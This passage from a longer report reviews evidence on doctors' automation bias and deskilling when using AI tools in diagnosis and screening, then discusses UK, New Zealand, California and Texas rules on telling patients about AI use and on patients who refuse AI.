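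Doctors who use AI scribes have at least heard the conversation. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 44% of 141 British GPs who used a scribe said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. The survey cannot show how many errors GPs miss, because they can report only those they noticed. The GPs who correct very little may have better software, or they may be reading less carefully.

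### Wrong advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in Pakistan that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

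Graders who did not know which advice each doctor had received gave the misled group an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained bad advice, so the misled doctors may have lost about 28 points on those. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the result shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they do worse than with none.

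*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a Spanish experiment in which 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in about half the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 57% of cases (29 of 51) if they could see it and in 40% (19 of 47) if they could not.

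Much of the apparent deference to the software may therefore be doctors independently making the same mistake as the software. The remaining gap of about 17 points could be due to chance. The assistant helped most in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter of cases doctors were about eight points less accurate with it. That last comparison was exploratory, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

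In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied whether citations persuade doctors to accept wrong answers. They built CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. The doctors also recorded whether each source supported CORA's answer.

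The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, a doctor who opens a source and finds it relevant has done roughly what regulators ask, and may become more confident in a wrong answer as a result.

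Experts sometimes change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing an AI's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched sides in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38. These figures count only switches across the 25% line, and the experts' overall performance still improved with the AI's help.

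*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassuring but indirect evidence from real clinics. It compared the notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support with those of doctors without it, and a computer classifier could hardly tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, although the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot. The comparison did not test whether doctors caught the chatbot's errors.

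### Breast screening

Much of the earlier evidence comes from studies of radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of studies of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong, a far higher proportion than with real software. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

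Results from actual screening are much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk that each scan showed cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the scans at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. The software also gave radiologists decision support as they read.

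According to Sánchez, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, and the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the final analysis, which counted interval cancers. These are found between screening rounds and so include many that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

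This trial provides the best evidence that doctors and AI can do better together than doctors alone, because it studied real patients and counted the cancers that surfaced later. It does not show that radiologists catch the software's mistakes, because it tested the sorting and the decision support together and had no group in which AI read alone. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

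Radiologists who use AI could find more cancers overall and still do worse on the few that the software misses. Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers as they examined 60 sets of mammograms. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% when they could see the AI's prompts. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. In Sweden, such misses were presumably rare enough for the gains on other cancers to outweigh them.

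Sánchez offers a plausible but untested explanation for why AI helps more in screening than in diagnosis. When software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist can check it at once by looking. A proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to reach. The potassium draft is in between, because the GP can check it fairly quickly if she opens the right letter, but the draft doesn't identify that letter.

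Doctors cannot find some faults by checking cases one at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out either figure.

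### When AI alone does better than a doctor using it

In the newest trials of written cases, doctors with AI were mostly no more accurate than AI alone. Mandatory review is based on the assumption that they are more accurate.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than they did. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that set its own assessment beside the doctor's and commented on both, which helped the doctors more. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases, and just over half of them saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving their own answers.

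| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 doctors | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 doctors | 71% | 83% | 88% (calculated from the published counts) |

The scores measure different things, so they should be compared only within a row. The gap between AI alone and doctors with AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two in their simulated consultations.

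The kidney specialists and their colleagues lost ground mainly by rejecting good advice. In 178 cases where a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer only 85 times. Bad advice did little damage. Of 69 answers that had been right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the risk when it disagreed and was wrong may have been higher.)

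Chanda and colleagues published counts detailed enough to put into the formula for review. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so they corrected about 34% of its errors. Of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, they ended up with the wrong answer in 67, or about 10%. Review would have reduced errors only if that figure had been below 4.8%. The doctors' final error rate was 17.4%, so they would have made fewer errors by accepting all of CORA's answers. However, they were answering exam-style questions rather than approving drafts, and in many of the 67 cases they kept their own first answer.

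Radiologists also underuse good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. In breast screening, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI alone with human readers on nearly 116,000 past cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.5 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests instead of 5.5%, which is about five or six extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

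Raj Rattan, the dental director of Dental Protection, warned in January 2026 that as AI improves the clinician may become "the weak link" who introduces errors into an otherwise reliable system (Rattan, in *To err is human*). This already seems to be true for written cases, and the models in these trials are older than those now on sale. If a written question contains all the relevant facts, requiring a doctor to decide the final answer will probably make it less accurate.

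In a clinic, unlike in the trials' written cases, nobody has gathered the relevant facts in advance. In the potassium case, the software's advice to wait might have been reasonable for a man who took only ramipril, but the GP can open the letter about spironolactone, ring him and hear that he feels faint. She could not do this with a written case. The trials therefore provide little evidence about errors that come from gaps in the record, which may be the ones doctors are best placed to catch. Researchers should test this directly by giving doctors a full record and the AI an incomplete one.

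Health services could also ask doctors to review only the drafts that software flags as doubtful. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 20 errors, if reviewers corrected 60% of the errors in the drafts they read but wrongly overturned 2% of the correct drafts, reviewing every draft would let about 28 errors reach patients, compared with 20 without review. If the software could pick out 100 doubtful drafts that contained 16 of the 20 errors, and doctors reviewed only those, about 12 errors would reach patients and doctors would have 900 fewer drafts to read.

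Rajpurkar proposes something similar for radiology. AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, with help from AI only when they were unsure. The Swedish trial was more cautious, since at least one radiologist still read every scan. Both arrangements depend on software that can identify the cases it might get wrong. In the example, four errors are in drafts that the software classified as safe, so no doctor would see them.

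Letting software settle the other 900 drafts is delegated use, so it would need the same authorisation and monitoring as any open delegation. That may still be more honest than asking a doctor to approve all 1,000, because if her review does not make the drafts more accurate, it mainly makes her liable for their errors.

### Whether relying on AI erodes skill

A doctor who stops interpreting results herself may lose the knowledge she needs to notice when the software is wrong.

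The most cited evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

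The fall could have other explanations. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a seasonal change or a general trend could have produced some of the fall. The patients may also have differed. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, there would have been fewer growths to find in the colonoscopies without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

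A larger Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

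Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and may have got used to waiting for its prompt, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may recover any lost skill after they stop using the software. Even if the loss is temporary, a patient could still get a worse colonoscopy on a day when the software is down.

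The Norwegian evidence also has gaps. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors is firmer because its margin of error seems to exclude a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two teams counted different growths.

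Early training with AI might even improve doctors' later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later colonoscopies among doctors who trained with the software, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. None of this work concerns GPs reading blood results. Finding a growth on a moving image depends partly on attention, while knowing that spironolactone raises potassium depends on memory, and these abilities may fade at different rates.

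### What improves checking

Everett and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to have doctors form their own view before they see the AI's. The 43 doctors who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, and the 27 who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher.

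The trial was a poor test of the remedy, despite its unfavourable result. The AI was usually right, so a doctor who copied all its answers would have scored well. A fair test would plant errors in the AI's output and compare how many each group caught. The researchers also noticed that the AI seemed to be influenced by the answers the doctors had pasted in, even though they had told it to analyse each case independently. Getting two independent opinions therefore requires hiding the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

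Writing an answer first does not guarantee that doctors will reject the AI's errors. Doctors in the dermatology study always wrote their answer first, but they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. It is unknown whether hiding the suggestion about a dangerous potassium result would help a GP keep her own view when the software disagreed, so regulators should ask for a trial before they require it.

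There is better evidence for warnings. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, set by the average rating from three other language models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

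This result is promising, and the method would be cheap to use. But the trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for most of the effect. Other models may also be better at detecting errors planted by researchers than errors they would make themselves. If none of the three can read the scanned letter about spironolactone, all of them might give a green light to the advice to wait two weeks.

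The format of an AI's explanation also affects whether doctors catch its errors. Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats in radiology. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The finding about lists is slightly surprising, because a list appears to leave the choice open. The dermatology study gives reason for caution about any explanation, since apparently supportive sources were associated with more misplaced trust as well as more justified trust.

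The evidence that training or more time helps doctors catch AI errors is weaker than one might expect. The 20-hour course did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice, but the study had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure switched from a right answer to a wrong one about as often as those without it, roughly 7% of the time, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. More time might therefore make such errors smaller but not less frequent. However, those experts had the whole sample in front of them, whereas a GP may need time to find a letter before checking the AI's output.

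The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A practice therefore cannot rely on figures from studies in dermatology or Pakistan and has to measure how well its own doctors review AI drafts. Planting errors in the drafts would show how many the doctors catch, and re-examining a sample of the drafts they changed would show how often they introduce errors into correct ones. Both checks take time. If the doctors caught 24 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, and at one planted error a week, that test would take most of a year.

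## What patients should be told about AI in their care

A patient can sometimes catch a mistake that his doctor has missed. For example, a man with a potassium of 6.1 knows that a hospital clinic put him on spironolactone. If he also knew that software had drafted the message telling him to wait a fortnight, and that it could not read hospital letters, he might ring the surgery. Whether anyone has to tell him about the software depends on where he lives, what the software did and, in some places, whether a clinician checked its work.

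### The UK's general duty and New Zealand's graded one

The GMC advises doctors to discuss new technologies with patients, including the other options and any uncertainties and limitations, so that patients can make informed decisions. It bases this advice on *Good medical practice* and its guidance on decision making and consent. But it calls the discussion "important", a weaker word than the "must" it uses for reporting device incidents, and it gives the same advice for a scribe as for software that discharges patients. Taken literally, the advice would have a GP explain the limits of her summarising tool to every patient whose blood result she opens.

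Consent law suggests a narrower duty. Since the *Montgomery* case of 2015, UK doctors have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court was considering treatments, not the software behind a decision, so it is uncertain how far the test applies to AI. The test would probably not require a GP to mention that software had summarised a normal result, but it might well require a clinic to say that no doctor would look at the photograph of a suspicious mole.

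The GMC's delegation rules support the same distinction. A doctor who delegates part of a patient's care to a colleague should tell the patient and explain why. It would be odd if she could delegate the same work to software without telling the patient. UK data protection law also entitles patients to know when software has made a significant decision about them with no meaningful human involvement.

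The Medical Council of New Zealand sets out several levels of duty. For low-risk AI, a simple statement is enough, covering how the doctor uses the AI and how she protects the patient's data. If high-risk AI influences clinical decisions, she must tell the patient explicitly. She needs informed consent in some situations, including when:

- an AI tool records the consultation, as a scribe does
- the patient's details leave the primary medical record, or help to train an AI, in a way that could identify him
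- the AI plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or the delivery of care.

The doctor decides how much detail to give, according to the risk and to what the patient or guardian can understand.

A scribe needs consent under these rules even if it does not influence treatment, because the patient may not want software to record a private conversation. The last item on the list is harder to apply, because the council does not define a "significant role" or say which AI is high-risk. In the potassium case, the AI's summary left out the drug that mattered most, although a tool that only summarises results sounds low-risk.

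### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and play at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer, and neither does advice that AI gives only to the doctor.

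The disclaimer is not required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), legislators added this exemption by amendment. The disclaimer rule was still in force in August 2026, when the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed it as existing law.

Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI, and neither exempts output that a doctor has reviewed. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis, or to recommend treatment from a patient's record, must tell her patients. She must also review the records that the AI creates, but doing so does not remove her duty to disclose. A regulator can suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who breaks the law three or more times. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside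 Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law does not specify how to disclose. A doctor could explain the AI during the appointment or put a sentence in a registration form.

The second law, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. If a provider uses AI "in relation to" a health service, the provider must notify the patient by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be given through a link to a web page. The law's scope is unclear because the provider must disclose that the patient is "interacting with" an AI system. That wording fits a chatbot that asks about symptoms but makes little sense for a tool that only the GP sees.

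Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the second law, after giving the provider 60 days to correct the violation. A patient who received no notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under that law. The American Medical Association also lists Utah, Illinois and Nevada among the states that have passed laws on AI in care, often including a duty to tell patients about it.

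The table applies four of these rules to the potassium case.

| Use | New Zealand | UK law on automated decisions | California | Texas, S.B. 1188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the result | Simple statement, or explicit notice if the tool counts as high-risk | No notice | No notice | Probably no notice |
| AI suggests waiting two weeks | Explicit notice | No notice | No notice, since the AI wrote nothing to the patient | Notice |
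| AI drafts the message and the GP checks it | Explicit notice, and consent if the AI's role is significant | No notice | Exempt | Notice |
| AI drafts the message and the GP reads one line | Consent, most likely | Notice, and a right to human intervention | Disclaimer due, but the log shows an approval | Notice |
| AI sends the message itself | Consent | Notice, and a right to human intervention | Disclaimer and contact details | Notice |

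### Whether a reviewed message needs a label

California's exemption for reviewed drafts has a sensible rationale. A doctor who reads a draft, checks it and agrees with it has made the message her own, and the patient gains little from knowing that AI drafted it. The exemption also gives a clinic a reason to have somebody read its drafts, since it can then send them without a disclaimer.

The law requires a provider to read and review a message before it can be sent without a disclaimer, so a signature alone does not meet the requirement. A GP who reads only the first line of a draft has done neither. But the law does not define review or require any record of it, and the provider need not be the patient's own doctor. In practice, a signature will usually be enough, because if the provider only skims the message, the log still shows an approval, the patient sees no disclaimer and nobody has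 a reason to ask questions.

Doctors can read an AI-drafted message and still miss its errors, as they did with most of the faulty drafts in an experiment by Biro and colleagues. A Californian clinic could have sent those messages to patients without a disclaimer, as long as the doctors had read them.

UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, labels AI-drafted messages even after a doctor has reviewed them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* gives the wording as "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. Members of the hospital system's AI committee debated whether the label was necessary, because doctors already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients, but they decided it was. Patient Safety Learning quotes their reasoning that an AI-assisted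 reply may not sound like the patient's usual doctor, and that patients who are told nothing may question whether the replies are authentic.

This label could also mislead. If the doctor approved the draft without reading it, the message contains a false statement about her review as well as any clinical error. It would be safer to say only that software drafted the message and that the named doctor is responsible for it.

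Like California's law, UK data protection law depends on what the reviewer did, which is a weakness because a doctor who skims her drafts is unlikely to report it. The ICO's draft criteria do at least describe what a proper review involves. New Zealand's consent rule would be just as hard to apply to her, because GPs don't ask patients to consent in advance to a careless review of their results. A duty to disclose works better if it depends on which tool is used, because the practice knows that beforehand.

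### Whether doctors should announce AI at all

Patients cannot choose or complain about something they do not know of, and many seem not to know whether AI is used in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were unsure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Yet the American Medical Association's surveys show that most physicians now use AI in their practices. Some of that use never affects a particular patient, but many patients have probably had AI in their care without realising it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that such patients may be "caught off guard" when software partly automates decisions about their health.

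In the Pew survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important that providers tell them about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 of the participants about particular tasks. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed scans, made a diagnosis or explained laboratory results. The figure was 72% for taking notes, 64% for ordering repeat prescriptions and 56% for booking appointments. This order fits New Zealand's graded rules, although a majority wanted to know even about booking. But it is easy to say yes in a survey, and people who want a notice may not read it.

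The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes companies, have issued national guidance. They advise hospitals to tell patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant".

In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen call this surprisingly strict. Surgeons do not ask patients to approve their choice of scalpel, and the scholars ask whether AI is different in kind. They also ask whether every radiology report would need a disclaimer, and how patients would interpret it. In their view, the guidance relies on the words "appropriate" and "relevant" instead of answering the hard questions. The Joint Commission has not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, but a court could still consult it when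 deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care.

In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a qualitative study of heart care, many participants thought openness about AI was essential for trust. Others saw no need for it once AI became a normal part of care. One patient was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved" as long as they got the result. A developer pointed out that doctors do not tell patients when they have looked something up in a book.

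Another objection is that explaining AI takes time. A GP who spent one minute on it with each of 30 patients a day would lose half an hour that she could have used to read her drafts.

The scalpel comparison works for a tool whose performance hardly varies between patients and which leaves the decision to the doctor. It fails for software that recommends what to do, or that has been tested less on people like the patient. DERM, for instance, has assessed relatively few people with black or brown skin, and a patient with dark skin might reasonably want to know that before relying on it.

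The critics have a stronger case about what notices contain. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. Without such checks, a doctor can tell a patient that AI was involved but not how well it works at that hospital. Such a notice doesn't help the patient decide anything, and patients will soon stop reading it if it appears in every letter.

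### What disclosure does to trust

Experiments suggest that doctors who mention AI lose some trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2025, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. Some descriptions of the doctor did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
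|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

All three kinds of AI lowered every score modestly, and the differences between them were not significant. A doctor who said she used AI for paperwork lost about as much trust as one who used it to diagnose. If that is also true in real clinics, telling patients about trivial tools reduces trust without giving them much useful information.

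*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, another randomised experiment from 2025, also found that mentioning AI reduced trust in the doctor and, partly as a result, people's intention to seek help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. The distrust was consistent across party, age, gender and education, although the researchers had expected Republicans to mind more.

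In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, doctors described openness about AI as important to patients' trust, but also said they would decide when and how to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure gives doctors a reason to keep quiet, because one who tells patients about AI may lose them to another who uses the same software without mentioning it. A rule requiring both to disclose would remove that advantage.

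Telling patients about AI use probably harms an established relationship less than the experiments suggest, because the participants were judging a stranger. A patient who has known his GP for ten years has better evidence of her competence than a sentence saying she uses AI. The comparison groups also never found out that a doctor had used AI without telling them. UC San Diego argues that patients may notice anyway, and could then lose more trust. A better experiment would tell some participants about the AI at the start and let others discover it later.

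Even a real fall in trust is not always bad for the patient. The man with high potassium would have been safer if he had trusted his message less. But people who avoid seeing a doctor because of AI could come to harm. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that 47% of US adults expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expect AI to improve it.

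### Notices that patients can use

Patients told the National Commission that they want to know when AI is part of their care. The MHRA says the Commission recommended a "proportionate approach" to keeping them informed. HTN reports that the Commission wants the whole health system to be more open about where AI is used in care pathways, and to communicate safety concerns better to patients and professionals. The government has accepted the recommendations, and the MHRA expects them to bring patients clearer information, better opportunities to raise concerns and a say in how AI is used.

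Much depends on how "proportionate" is interpreted. Patrick Murphy, a policy adviser at the Professional Standards Authority, drew on its February workshop with patients and regulators when he wrote that it should be clear when AI is being used, what role it plays and what patients can do "if something feels wrong". Neither Texas law covers the last point, but California's disclaimer at least comes with a way to reach a human.

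A practice could list all its AI tools on its website and in its registration leaflet, and give individual notices only when the patient can act on the information. For the potassium message, the notice might read: "Software drafted this message from your GP record. It may not know about medicines that a hospital has started. If you take any, please ring us today." This is more useful than a general statement that AI can make mistakes, because the man can check whether a hospital started any of the tablets he has at home.

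The practice would have to know about the gap before it could write that notice, which is another reason for makers to tell buyers what their software cannot read. The notice does not relieve the GP of the duty to open the clinic letter, even if the patient fails to ring.

If AI will make a decision without a clinician, the patient should be able to refuse beforehand, not just be notified. *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), the response to the Commission's report from BACP, a British professional body for counsellors, calls for meaningful choice, informed consent and "appropriate opt-outs". A right to be consulted about how the NHS uses AI in general does not give a patient that choice.

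### When a patient refuses

In the Pew survey, 53% of US adults said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. Most (63%) wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Neither California's disclaimer law nor the two Texas laws give patients a right to care without AI.

New Zealand's rule is the most practical. A doctor who needs informed consent to use AI must tell the patient how declining would affect his care, and record whether he consented. The GMC advises doctors to discuss other options, which implies that a patient may choose one but does not guarantee that one exists. In general, a competent adult in the UK can refuse a treatment but cannot insist on a particular alternative. So a patient may refuse to let DERM assess his mole, but that does not entitle him to see a dermatologist by a particular date.

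The effect of a patient's refusal depends mostly on the tool. A doctor can switch off an AI scribe and type the note herself, which takes her a few minutes. She can also write her own reply to a patient's message. Software that summarises every result in a practice's inbox may have no setting to leave one patient out, so the practice should ask the supplier before buying it. Exempting a patient from software that ranks scans by urgency is harder still, because the department must then decide where to place that patient's scan in the queue.

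Refusing AI can also mean worse care. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers than standard screening. If a screening programme let women refuse AI, its staff would have to explain this difference to anyone inclined to refuse, without pressing her to accept.

Little published evidence shows how often patients refuse AI or what happens to them afterwards. A patient who must wait three extra months for a human is much less free to refuse AI than one whose doctor can turn off a microphone, even if both signed the same consent form. Clinics that already record consent could also record each refusal, the care the patient received instead and how long the patient waited for it.
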